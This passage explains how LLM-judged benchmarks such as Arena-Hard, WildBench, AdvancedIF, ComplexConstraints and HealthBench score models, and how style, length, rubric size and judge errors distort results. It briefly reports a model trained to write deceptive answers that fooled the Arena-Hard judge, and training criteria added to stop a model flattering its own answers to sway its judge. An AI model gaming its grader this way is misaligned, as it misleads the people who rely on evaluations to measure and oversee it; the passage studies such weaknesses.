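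It also matters which of the two win rates a paper emphasises. Yuan and colleagues compared HyPO with an earlier method, SimPO, in four main settings. In three, HyPO's raw and length-controlled win rates were both three to eight points higher. In the fourth, which used a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, the raw win rate rose from 40.0% to 47.9%, but the length-controlled one rose only from 38.4% to 38.9%. That half-point gain is smaller than the standard errors of one to two points that AlpacaEval lists for most models on its first version, and those errors don't account for verdicts that change when the judge grades the same answers again.

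## Arena-Hard and WildBench: difficult prompts from real users

The choice of prompts can decide which of two models looks better. On AlpacaEval 2, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained with SimPO, had a length-controlled win rate of 44.7%, while the standard Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters had 34.4%. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tested both on harder requests from real chatbot users. The larger model scored higher overall, although the smaller one kept up on creative tasks and requests for information. More than half of AlpacaEval's prompts are requests for information, while 6% involve coding and 3% maths.

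Arena-Hard, another benchmark of difficult requests from real users, also put the larger model ahead, by 41.1% to 33.8%.

### How 200,000 requests became 500 prompts

Researchers at UC Berkeley built Arena-Hard v0.1, the first version, in 2024 from requests that users had typed into Chatbot Arena. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the selection, which was almost entirely automatic. The researchers started with 200,000 requests, removed duplicates, longer conversations and anything not in English, and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics.

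GPT-4 Turbo then checked each prompt for seven qualities (specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application) and gave it one point for each quality present. "Yo, what up my brother" got no points, while a request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video got all seven. The team discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged below five, then drew two prompts from each of 250 randomly chosen topics.

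These qualities favour technical requests. Lin and colleagues found that over 57% of the prompts concern coding and debugging, so a gain on v0.1 may mostly mean that the model has become more helpful to programmers.

### Five verdicts and one score

On Arena-Hard v0.1, the judge is the same GPT-4 Turbo preview that grades AlpacaEval 2. It compares each answer with one from the March 2023 version of GPT-4. It first writes its own answer to the prompt, then looks for mistakes in the two answers and picks one of five verdicts: either answer is significantly or slightly better, or the two tie.

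The judge compares each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, because order can affect its choice. This makes 1,000 verdicts per model. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) had GPT-4o pick the better of two answers to Arena-Hard prompts, and its choice changed with the order in 50.7% of cases. Their instructions didn't offer a tie, so many of these pairs may have been close.

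To get a score, the software turns the verdicts into wins and losses. A significant win counts as three wins, a slight win as one and a tie as half a win, according to Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*. Here is an invented example:

| Verdict on the new model | Number of verdicts | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 100 | 300 | 0 |
| Slightly better | 300 | 300 | 0 |
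| Tie | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Slightly worse | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Significantly worse | 150 | 0 | 450 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 800 |

The software then fits a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their games. It gives every model a strength β and assumes that:

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B)

Fitting the Bradley-Terry model finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most likely. In the example, the new model's strength is 0.13 below the baseline's, because the natural logarithm of 700/800 is −0.13. The logistic function turns this difference into a probability of 46.7%, which is the model's score. Since each model is compared only with the baseline, the score equals its share of the weighted wins, 700 out of 1,500. The two can differ once the regression also includes style.

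The new model in this example got 400 favourable verdicts and 400 unfavourable ones, so its plain win rate would be 50%. It scores lower because more of its losses than its wins were heavy. An Arena-Hard score is therefore not the share of prompts on which the model gave the better answer.

The weights also make the score sensitive to how harsh the judge is. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), an earlier post by the Berkeley team, replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge. Claude 3 Opus rarely called an answer "significantly better", even when the other contained a coding error. Yi-34B's score rose from 23.1% to 46.6%, while that of the June 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 37.9% to 30.6%. A milder judge helps models that often lose badly, but mildness can't explain the fall in GPT-4's score, so the two judges must also have preferred different answers.

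### Separability

Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard to tell similar models apart, such as two versions from the same training run. They measured this with separability, the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of the 190 pairs among 20 models, compared with 83.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and only 22.6% for MT-Bench.

A benchmark can have high separability and still rank models in the wrong order, as could happen if its judge always chose the longer answer. So the team also measured agreement with Chatbot Arena's human votes. A pair of models counts as +1 if both rankings separate them and put the same one ahead, −1 if both separate them but put different ones ahead, and 0 if either ranking fails to separate them. The average was 90.9% for Arena-Hard, 82.5% for AlpacaEval 2 and 26.6% for MT-Bench.

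Choosing prompts carefully seems to have improved agreement with the human ranking more than it improved separability. In a smaller test with one verdict per prompt, two random sets of 500 Chatbot Arena prompts each had a separability of about 75%, compared with 80.5% for Arena-Hard. Their agreement was 57.5% and 66.1%, compared with 84.2% for Arena-Hard.

However, these figures come from models of very different ability, with scores from 8.6% for Vicuna 33B to 82.6% for GPT-4 Turbo. Most of the confidence intervals extend about two points either side of the score, so two models generally need to be more than four points apart to count as separated. Many pairs in the test had much larger gaps, but two versions from one training run often don't.

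### What changed in version 2

Version 2, from 2025, keeps the method of v0.1 but little else. It has two sets of prompts, each with its own baseline and score. The hard set has 500 new prompts (253 on coding and 247 on maths) and uses OpenAI's o3-mini as the baseline. The creative-writing set has 250 prompts and uses Gemini 2.0 Flash. According to the documentation, Gemini 2.5 is the official judge and GPT-4.1 is an alternative, but Yorke found that the code used GPT-4.1 by default.

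The official score also uses style control, which Li and colleagues had tested on v0.1. Style control extends AlpacaEval's idea of length control to formatting. It adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four z values measure how the two answers differ in length and in density of headings, bold type and lists. Each γ measures how strongly the corresponding difference affects the judge's preference. The score is the predicted win rate against the baseline when every z is zero, as if both answers had the same style.

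The software divides each difference by the sum of the two values before rescaling it. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) have a relative difference of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens have one of 0.33. AlpacaEval's formula uses the absolute difference, so it would treat the two cases the same.

Style control removes the reward for padding. When Li and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B to give as much detail as possible, its raw score on Arena-Hard v0.1 rose from 44.5% to 53.5%, but its style-controlled score fell from 41.7% to 39.8%. Asking for as much formatting as possible hardly changed the raw score but lowered the style-controlled score to 34.9%. None of the style instructions they tried on three models raised a style-controlled score. A change of style can still lower a model's style-controlled score by several points, which matters if post-training happens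 to change the model's style.

All models share the same four γ values, whereas AlpacaEval estimates the effect of length separately for each model. Adding a model can therefore shift the scores of the others. GPT-4.1 mini's published score on the hard set is 48.6%. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-4.1 mini at 51.3% after adding two of its own models to the leaderboard. The scores probably differ because the new models changed the estimated effects of style.

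### Why the two versions can't be compared

A score of 50% means parity with the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on v0.1 and with o3-mini on the hard set of v2. The versions differ in more than their baselines, and no formula converts one score into the other. The results for three models that were almost tied on v0.1 show this. The v0.1 figures, from Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, are average verdicts on a scale from 0 to 1. The v2 scores come from Liu, Yu and colleagues.

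| Model | v0.1, average verdict | v2 hard, raw | v2 hard, style-controlled | v2 creative, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-V2-Chat | 0.716 | 14.6% | 14.3% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 0.715 | 8.7% | 8.2% | 36.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.714 | 16.2% | 27.4% | 47.2% |

Models with the same score on v0.1 score 8%, 14% or 27% on the hard prompts in v2. Rankings also vary within v2, where Nemotron is behind Athene on hard prompts but ahead of it on creative writing.

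Individual verdicts are also less stable than the scores. Yorke had GPT-4.1 compare the same answers by GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini several times. The overall score moved by about one point between runs, but the verdict (a win for either model or a tie) changed on 21.2% of the prompts. When Yorke shortened the judge's instructions and asked for a verdict without reasoning, the score fell by about four points. Editing the judge's instructions can therefore change the score by as much as many training gains do.

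### WildBench's tasks and checklists

WildBench has 1,024 tasks from WildChat, the collection of chatbot conversations that also supplied IFBench's requests. Lin and colleagues removed very short, toxic and near-identical requests, then had three language models rate the difficulty of the rest. They dropped tasks that all three models found easy, sampled 1,500 of the remaining tasks in roughly the original mix of categories, and had people remove the ones that made no sense.

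The resulting requests average 979 characters, compared with 406 on Arena-Hard, and some come after as many as four earlier turns of conversation. One user asked for a "beautiful and poetic" essay of more than 1,200 words on the economic impact of the G20 summit, with plenty of data and some references to ancient Indian history.

For each task, the judge receives a checklist of five to ten questions. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote the checklists, and people reviewed them. The checklist for the G20 essay includes questions about whether the essay has more than 1,200 words and whether it includes the historical references. These questions resemble rubric criteria, but the judge doesn't mark each one as met or not met, and no formula adds them up, so a WildBench score isn't the percentage of criteria that a response meets. The judge is also told not to limit its assessment to the checklist.

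WildBench has two scores, both judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The first, WB-Reward, compares a model's answers with a baseline model's. An answer gets +1 if it is much better, +0.5 if slightly better, 0 for a tie, and −0.5 or −1 if slightly or much worse. The leaderboard multiplies the average by 100, so zero means the model is on par with the baseline. Lin and colleagues averaged the results over three baselines of different strength, so that weak and strong models alike are likely to be compared with one near their own level. GPT-4o scored 1.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, 46.3 against Claude 3 Haiku and 59.3 against Llama 2 70B, for an overall WB-Reward of 35.7.

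WB-Score grades each answer on its own from 1 to 10. The software subtracts 5, the grade for a barely acceptable answer, and doubles the result. The leaderboard then multiplies this by ten, so GPT-4o's 65.3 corresponds to an average grade of about 8.3. This scale makes gains look large, because a two-point rise on the leaderboard is only a tenth of a point in the judge's average grade.

### When a narrow win becomes a tie

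WB-Reward can also include a rule against long answers. If the winning answer is only slightly better and is more than K characters longer than the other, the verdict becomes a tie. Users of the leaderboard can choose K, and Lin and colleagues recommend 500. Suppose that a model always writes more than the baseline, whose answers have 2,300 characters:

| Length of the model's answer | Verdict on the model's answer | Without the rule | With K = 500 |
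|---|---|---|---|
| 2,900 | slightly better | +0.5 | 0 |
| 2,700 | slightly better | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3,600 | much better | +1 | +1 |
| 3,100 | slightly worse | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average × 100 | | 37.5 | 25 |

Only the first verdict changes. That answer won narrowly but is 600 characters longer than the baseline's, so its win no longer counts. The second answer is within the length limit, and the third won clearly. The last answer was longer but lost narrowly, and the rule doesn't cancel narrow losses by the longer answer.

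Lin and colleagues chose 500 because it gave the highest correlation with human ratings from Chatbot Arena, but the rule raised the correlation only from 0.973 to 0.976 across 14 models. Among the top six models, it was 0.984 with or without the rule. The rule may still matter for models trained to write long answers, which this comparison didn't test.

### What each remedy leaves in place

Style control is the most thorough of these remedies, since it covers formatting as well as length and also corrects large wins. But it corrects only for the features in the regression, so any preference a judge has for a confident tone or flattery still affects the score. As with AlpacaEval's length control, the regression can also attribute differences in quality to style when a better answer needs more words or a list.

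Corrections for style can be very large. In the creative-writing results of Liu, Yu and colleagues, style control raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 22.8% to 47.2% and lowered OpenThinker2-32B from 35.3% to 4.2%. If the regression's estimate of the style effect is off by a fifth in such cases, the error is as large as a five-point gain from training.

The tie rule is much easier to check, because anyone can see which verdicts it changed and why. However, it ignores formatting, and it lets a model pad every answer by 499 characters without penalty, which is a lot for a short email but very little for a long report. The rule also cancels narrow wins earned with useful extra detail.

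A checklist directs the judge's attention to what the user asked for, which should make padding less persuasive, but it doesn't correct for length, and a longer answer has more chances to cover every item. WB-Score relies on the checklist alone. Removing the checklist lowered the correlation with human ratings from 0.925 to 0.905, a small difference given how few models were compared. The checklist seems most useful for catching a missing requirement, such as the Indian history in the G20 essay, which neither the tie rule nor style control would detect.

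It makes sense to combine a checklist with one of the other two, as WB-Reward does with the tie rule. But a model can still learn to mislead the judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that, by writing deceptive answers, came second on both sets of Arena-Hard v2 with style control.

### Use in 2026

Post-training papers still report Arena-Hard regularly. Liu, Yu and colleagues used both sets of v2, and *SP2DPO* includes the Arena-Hard judge's instructions in its appendix. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) reports raw and style-controlled win rates alongside both AlpacaEval 2 win rates. Its raw Arena-Hard score for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before further training is 33.8%. The paper probably used v0.1, because the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scores only 8.9% on the hard set of v2 with its usual baseline, which almost certainly rules out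 that setup.

It is less clear how many training papers still report WildBench. Its prompts remain useful for research on judges. In 2025, Liu, Liu and Cohan used them to check whether models that write better answers are also better judges.

Even scores labeled "Arena-Hard v2" don't always come from the same test. *SPARD* (2026) reports win rates on the creative-writing set with GPT-4o as the judge and o1 as the baseline, so its scores aren't comparable with the official ones. It also cites a 98.6% correlation with human rankings, but Li and colleagues measured this on v0.1 with a different judge. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the 750 prompts as evenly split between technical and creative tasks, although there are twice as many technical ones. If its score is an average over all the prompts, the technical ones count for two thirds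 of it.

*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) departs furthest from the original Arena-Hard. It uses the name "Arena Hard v2.0" for an evaluation in which a judge grades creativity, relevance and language quality from 1 to 10. These grades can't be compared with win rates on any version of the benchmark.

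## AdvancedIF and ComplexConstraints: expert rubrics for everyday instructions

AdvancedIF and ComplexConstraints, both newer than WildBench, count how many of a user's requirements an answer meets. WildBench's scores don't show this, because its judge receives a checklist but doesn't mark the items. Experts wrote the prompts and criteria for both newer benchmarks, and the main score is the task pass rate, the share of answers that meet every criterion.

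### Three settings in AdvancedIF

AdvancedIF is a 2025 benchmark that Meta built with help from Surge AI. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides its 1,645 prompts into three settings. Each single-turn prompt puts six or more instructions into one message, such as instructions about tone, length and what to leave out. In the multi-turn setting, the last request in a conversation depends on earlier ones. For example, a user asks for family-friendly songs, then rules out the Beatles, and finally asks for songs that weren't on the earlier lists. The criteria for the last answer cover all of these conditions. The third setting tests whether a model obeys its system prompt, the text that a developer places before a conversation to set rules such as a maximum length or a language.

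The person who wrote each prompt also wrote its rubric, with up to 20 criteria, and other people then reviewed the rubric in several rounds. This should keep the criteria close to what the writer meant. The team kept only prompts that a model had failed, so the benchmark is harder than everyday use, and a 75% task pass rate doesn't mean that a model fails a quarter of everyday requests.

The judge is OpenAI's o3-mini. The table shows the size of each setting and the task pass rates of three models that reasoned before answering:

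| Setting | Prompts | Criteria per prompt | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 402 | 7.4 | 86.9% | 83.4% | 75.9% |
| Multi-turn | 736 | 6.1 | 73.9% | 73.3% | 61.8% |
| System prompt | 507 | 9.8 | 72.8% | 67.3% | 53.8% |
| Average | | | 77.9% | 74.7% | 63.8% |

The average gives each setting the same weight, although the multi-turn setting has nearly twice as many prompts as the single-turn one. Weighting every prompt equally would put GPT-5 at 76.7%. The amount of reasoning affects the scores more than the weighting does. With reasoning close to the minimum, GPT-5's average fell by only 2.4 points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 68.4% to 60.9%.

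AdvancedIF mostly doesn't check whether an answer is true, because the writers avoided prompts that test factual knowledge. One sample rubric, for a list of hikes in the Ozarks, checks that every entry ends with a walking time in the right format and that the hikes run from shortest to longest, but not that the times are correct. The judge also grades only the last answer in a conversation, so a model can fail to follow an instruction halfway through and still pass.

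### RIFL and the all-or-nothing reward

He and colleagues also used rubrics for training, in a method called RIFL (Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning). They applied it to Llama 4 Maverick, one of Meta's open models. Experts can't write rubrics for every training prompt, so the team first trained a copy of Maverick to write them, using 20,000 to 30,000 expert examples, and had it produce rubrics for about 10,000 prompts. They trained a second copy as the judge, using verdicts that experts had given and explained. In the main training stage, Maverick answered the prompts, and the judge checked each answer against the prompt's rubric. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 if it missed any. The team added two criteria to every rubric to stop the model from praising its own answers to sway the judge.

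Maverick's AdvancedIF score rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. A different model from the training judge, o3-mini, graded the final answers, so the gain is less likely to come from exploiting the training judge's weaknesses, though the two judges may share some. Maverick's score on MultiChallenge, a benchmark of long conversations, rose 2.9 points, while its IFEval score stayed at about 90%.

The team also tried two other rewards: the share of criteria met, and the average of that share and the all-or-nothing reward.

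| Reward | Single-turn | Multi-turn | System prompt | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7% | 51.0% | 42.4% | 51.4% |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4% | 56.4% | 51.5% | 58.1% |
| Share of criteria met | 49.8% | 64.4% | 46.5% | 53.6% |
| Half of each | 55.7% | 53.3% | 49.5% | 52.8% |

He and colleagues conclude that the strictest reward, all-or-nothing, works best and that the mixed reward comes second. But the mixed reward's scores in the three settings average 52.8%, not the printed 55.7%, which puts it last. The row for the share of criteria met is the only one where the single-turn score is lower than the multi-turn score, so the two numbers may have been swapped. If they are correct, this reward did eight points better than all-or-nothing on multi-turn conversations, the largest of the three settings, but made single-turn answers much worse than before training.

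All-or-nothing has the best average in either case, which is unsurprising because it rewards exactly what the benchmark measures. The main results come from single training runs, so they don't show how much results vary between runs.

### Rules that depend on each other

Surge AI argues that leading models have largely mastered the kind of instructions in AdvancedIF, which it describes as simple, explicit and independent of one another. It built ComplexConstraints, with 75 public prompts and 1,559 criteria, to test instructions that interact. The company has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells such rubrics, but its examples do look harder. In one prompt, which has 18 criteria, the owner of an Indian restaurant needs a weekly staff schedule. Some employees can't prepare pork for religious reasons, every night shift needs a dishwasher, and a shift with a trainee needs extra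 staff. Moving someone to fix one problem can cause another.

Another prompt, with 33 criteria, concerns a film shoot where four crew members have tested positive for COVID. The model has to write a memo to the crew, a contact-tracing list, a new shooting schedule and a letter to the bond company. The memo must not name the sick crew members, and the schedule must follow union rules on rest.

Some criteria cover requirements that the user didn't state. The writers restate the user's aim in their own words before writing any criteria, because criteria based on a literal reading can reward a useless answer. In an example from Surge AI's post on its training data, a user asks for the last three characters of each filename to get the file extension. Taking three characters works for ".pdf" but not for ".jpeg" or ".c". A criterion that required only the last three characters would penalise an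 answer that solved the user's problem.

According to Mehta and colleagues, the writers test each criterion on the judge. The writer grades a reference answer by hand and checks that the judge gives the same verdict. The writer then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. For the email declining an invitation, the writer would delete the sentence about next year, and the judge would have to switch from "met" to "not met". This second test catches a judge that approves nearly everything, which would pass the first.

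These tests also expose vague wording. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge flagged the words "his heart". The writer then defined alliteration as the repetition of stressed consonants at the start of words, and the judge graded both versions correctly. This procedure doesn't rule out errors on other answers, because a model may write something much closer to the borderline than either version.

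On June 3, 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led the public leaderboard with a task pass rate of 40.4%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 38.7%. Two of the 18 models passed no tasks. By early December, Gemini 4 Hydrogen had the highest score, 73.7%, according to Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, which collects the company's leaderboards. Gemini 4 Neon had 72.9%, and the next four models had between 70.1% and 70.9%. The page doesn't name the measure, but it is presumably still the task pass rate. With only 75 prompts, the 95% interval for a score of 73.7% is about ten points on either side, so these scores don't reliably rank the six models.

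### How one point becomes eight

In the June results, GPT-5.4 passed 4.9% of tasks and its successor GPT-5.5 passed 38.7%. The rubrics have about 21 criteria on average, so a much smaller improvement on individual criteria could produce this jump.

Suppose that a model meets each criterion with probability p, and that meeting one criterion makes it neither more nor less likely to meet another. The probability of meeting all n criteria is then p multiplied by itself n times:

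Task pass rate = pⁿ

With 21 criteria, a task pass rate of 4.9% corresponds to a criterion pass rate of about 87%, and 38.7% corresponds to about 96%. The 34-point gain in task pass rate could therefore come from a gain of about nine points in criterion pass rate.

The effect of each extra point depends on where the model starts. This table uses 20 criteria per prompt:

| Criterion pass rate | Task pass rate | Gain in task pass rate |
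|---|---|---|
| 80% to 81% | 1.2% to 1.5% | 0.3 points |
| 90% to 91% | 12% to 15% | 3 points |
| 95% to 96% | 36% to 44% | 8 points |
| 98% to 99% | 67% to 82% | 15 points |

The task pass rate barely rises when a weak model meets more of the criteria, but it rises by eight points or more for each point a strong model gains on criteria met. Two papers can therefore report very different gains for the same improvement in the answers if one counts criteria and the other counts tasks.

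The number of criteria also affects comparisons within a benchmark. On AdvancedIF, GPT-5 had its lowest task pass rate in the system-prompt setting, which has the most criteria per prompt. If its misses were independent, it met about 98% of single-turn criteria, 97% of system-prompt criteria and 95% of multi-turn criteria, which would make the multi-turn criteria the hardest for it.

In practice, misses aren't independent, because some prompts are harder than others and a single mistake can break several criteria. If the restaurant schedule puts the wrong person on Tuesday night, it may both violate that person's day off and leave the shift without a dishwasher.

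With 20 criteria per prompt, a model that meets 95% of all criteria could pass anywhere from 0% to 95% of tasks, depending on how its misses are distributed. Across 100 prompts, it misses 100 of the 2,000 criteria. If it misses one on every prompt, it passes no tasks. If all the misses fall on five prompts, it passes 95% of tasks. If the misses are independent, it passes about 36%.

The same gain in criterion pass rate can also raise the task pass rate by different amounts. A one-point gain in criterion pass rate means fixing 20 misses. If each failed prompt has only one miss, this adds 20 points to the task pass rate. If each failed prompt misses every criterion, it adds at most one point, and it adds nothing if the fixes are spread over prompts that still have other misses.

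In practice, missed criteria seem to be strongly concentrated in some of the tasks. Nanonets' *Complex Constraints* reports that the company's own system met 90.0% of the criteria and passed 45.0% of the tasks. If each task had 21 criteria and misses were independent, a criterion pass rate of 90% would give a task pass rate of only 11%. A company's test of its own product is weak evidence that the product is good, but the gap between the two rates is informative even if the judge was somewhat lenient.

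So neither rate can replace the other. The task pass rate is closer to what a restaurant owner needs, since a schedule with one illegal shift isn't usable. But a good film-shoot answer also counts as a failure if one sentence isn't quite calm enough. Reporting both rates shows whether training fixed the last mistake in nearly perfect answers or several mistakes in bad ones.

### What training on ComplexConstraints improved

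Mehta and colleagues also built 1,000 training prompts, separate from the 75 public ones, and used about 900 of them to train Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. The reward was the share of criteria met, which had done worse than an all-or-nothing reward in the RIFL experiments.

The two models' starting points may explain the different choices. Maverick already passed about half of AdvancedIF's tasks, so an all-or-nothing reward gave it plenty of successes to learn from. Qwen3-4B met only 58% of the criteria, and the median prompt had 19, so it would almost never have met all of them and an all-or-nothing reward would have given it little to learn from. In another Surge AI experiment, with a larger model and tasks that required tools, switching from pass-or-fail to criterion-by-criterion rewards raised the share of tasks that gave any training signal from 16.8% to 82.7%.

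The team tested the trained model on the remaining prompts from the training set, on AdvancedIF and on MultiChallenge. MultiChallenge has 273 conversations in which a good final answer depends on something from an earlier turn, such as a standing instruction or a detail about the user. A judge grades the final answer against criteria people wrote for each conversation.

| Test | Measure | Before | After | Gain |
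|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out ComplexConstraints prompts | Criterion pass rate | 57.9% | 73.4% | 15.5 points |
| AdvancedIF | Task pass rate | 28.2% | 36.6% | 8.4 points |
| MultiChallenge | Task pass rate | 41.1% | 51.2% | 10.1 points |

The first gain isn't comparable with the other two because it counts individual criteria. Even after that gain, the model is far from reliable on these prompts. If it met each criterion independently 73.4% of the time, it would complete fewer than 1% of tasks with 19 criteria.

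Mehta and colleagues point out that the trained model nearly matched Qwen3-235B, which is about 60 times as large and scored 73.9%. The comparison favours the small model because it was trained on prompts from the same writers as the test prompts and reasons before it answers, while the version of Qwen3-235B used answers directly.

The gains on the other two benchmarks are better evidence that the model learned something general. All the training prompts were single messages, yet the largest gains came on conversations and system prompts. On MultiChallenge conversations that test whether a model keeps following an early instruction, the score rose from 23.6% to 45.7%. In one conversation, the user first asks for answers of at most three sentences and, eight turns later, asks how to photograph the Milky Way. The original model wrote five sentences in all four attempts, and the trained model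 wrote three every time.

Mehta and colleagues suggest that tracking 19 requirements in one message is the same skill as tracking requirements that build up over a conversation. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it. The model may instead have learned to include relevant details from its reasoning in its answers. In one conversation, the user said they loved sending flowers and later needed a gift idea. The original model mentioned the flowers in its reasoning but not in its answer, while the trained model recommended a bouquet.

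AdvancedIF is also weaker evidence than MultiChallenge because it isn't a fully independent test. Mehta and colleagues stress that different people wrote its rubrics, but their employer helped Meta build AdvancedIF, so the two benchmarks may reflect similar ideas about what makes a good criterion.

Second, the results come from a single training run. The gains on both outside benchmarks are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of prompts, but a second run might have produced noticeably different gains.

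Third, the experiment has no control group. Training on rubrics written by a language model, or on the same prompts with a simpler reward, might have helped just as much. Surge AI compares its 8.4-point gain on AdvancedIF with RIFL's 6.7 to suggest that expert rubrics are worth the cost, though it admits the comparison isn't controlled. The two models started at 28% and 51%, so the difference in gains shows very little about the rubrics.

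### Which criteria judges get wrong

Judge errors affect the task pass rate the same way model errors do. If a judge wrongly and independently rejects 1% of the criteria that an answer meets, a perfect answer to a prompt with 20 criteria passes only 82% of the time. At 2%, it passes 67% of the time.

AdvancedIF's judge, o3-mini, is less accurate than that. The paper reports that it agreed with experts on 86.4% of criteria. It was much better at recognising when an answer met a criterion than when it didn't. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and oversights, was 0.92 for criteria that were met and 0.63 for those that weren't.

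RubricEval, Pan and colleagues' benchmark for judges, shows where such errors occur. It has 3,486 judgments on single criteria, 2,244 of them from AdvancedIF. To find difficult cases, the team had four models grade complete rubrics and discarded every criterion they all agreed on. The four models then graded each remaining criterion separately. If they now agreed, the criterion went into the easier set. If not, two other models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the arguments, and the criterion went into the hard set only if both reached the same verdict.

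| Judge | Balanced accuracy, easier set | Balanced accuracy, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.41% | 55.97% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.87% | 63.85% |
| o3-mini | 87.17% | 70.24% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.55% | 75.89% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on missed ones, so a judge that always answers "met" gets 50%. On the hard set, Gemini 3 Pro reached 83% and o3 reached 85%, though o3 had an advantage because it helped decide the reference answers. Some of those answers may be wrong, since people agreed with them 85% of the time in a sample of 160 judgments.

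Judges had trouble with vague criteria, such as whether an answer stays in character, keeps to the topic or completes the task. People may well disagree about these too. Judges also had trouble with criteria about format, although the correct verdict there is usually clear. Pan and colleagues suggest checking format with a program, as IFEval does, and a benchmark could easily combine program checks with judges. Other weaknesses are specific to one judge. GPT-4o was right on only 61% of criteria about the order of items, whereas the other three judges in this comparison were right on 80% to 95%.

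Judges are also more accurate when they grade one criterion at a time. When GPT-4.1 explained its reasoning, its balanced accuracy was 82% grading each criterion separately and 70% grading the whole rubric at once. Without explanations, the figures were 75% and 63%. With a long list, a judge may overlook an item, or one verdict may influence the next.

The real advantage is probably smaller, because two of the study's choices favour grading criteria one at a time. Pan and colleagues had discarded the criteria on which whole-rubric grading gave a unanimous verdict, and the correct answers in the easier set are themselves verdicts on single criteria. Grading one at a time also takes more calls to the judge, 20 instead of one for a prompt with 20 criteria. AdvancedIF gives o3-mini the whole rubric at once, which takes 1,645 calls per model. Grading each criterion separately would take about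 12,400.

Different judges' scores are also closer when they grade each criterion separately. Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same answers by a small Qwen model to prompts from CFBench, another instruction-following benchmark. When the judges graded whole rubrics without explaining their reasoning, the criterion pass rate ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. When they explained their reasoning and graded one criterion at a time, it ranged from 62% to 74%. That 12-point gap is still larger than the gains Qwen3-4B made on AdvancedIF and MultiChallenge.

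## HealthBench: rubrics written by physicians

AdvancedIF avoids prompts that test factual knowledge. A medical benchmark can't do that, because an answer can follow every instruction and still harm the patient. OpenAI therefore had physicians write the rubrics for HealthBench, its 2025 benchmark of health conversations.

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations in 49 languages, some with patients and some with clinicians. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries worked on it. They wrote 48,562 different criteria covering accuracy, completeness, communication, attention to context and instruction following. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, though some broader ones recur. The average conversation has about 11 criteria.

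OpenAI uses GPT-4.1 as the judge, but other versions of *HealthBench* may use a different model. For example, the *HealthBench* page for the UK government's testing software lists GPT-4o-mini as the default judge.

### From points to a score

Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Positive points reward something a good answer should do, and negative points penalise a fault that the judge finds. The score for one conversation is:

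Score = points of all criteria met ÷ sum of the positive points

Suppose a parent asks how to use paracetamol for a six-year-old's fever. The model explains that the dose depends on the child's weight and says how often the parent can repeat it. But it doesn't list any warning signs, and it suggests trying aspirin if paracetamol fails, although aspirin can cause a rare and dangerous illness in children. An invented rubric might look like this:

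| Criterion | Points | Verdict | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the dose depends on the child's weight | +8 | met | 8 |
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care | +7 | not met | 0 |
| States the minimum time between doses | +6 | met | 6 |
| States the maximum number of doses per day | +4 | met | 4 |
| Recommends aspirin | −9 | met | −9 |

The answer earns 9 of a possible 25 points, or 36%. Without the aspirin it would have earned 18 points, or 72%. An answer that only recommended aspirin would score −36%, because penalties don't count towards the maximum. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, and the software raises a negative average to zero.

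A penalty lowers the score less when a rubric has more positive points. If the positive criteria added up to 50 points instead of 25, recommending aspirin would lower the score by 18 percentage points instead of 36.

If the same answer also recommended ten times the correct dose of paracetamol, it would still score 36%, because none of the five criteria covers the dose.

OpenAI also reports results on two subsets. HealthBench Hard contains difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus uses only 34 broad criteria that several physicians agreed on. The Consensus subset no longer separates strong models. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), eight models from GPT-5 onwards all scored between 94% and 97% on it.

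### HealthBench Professional

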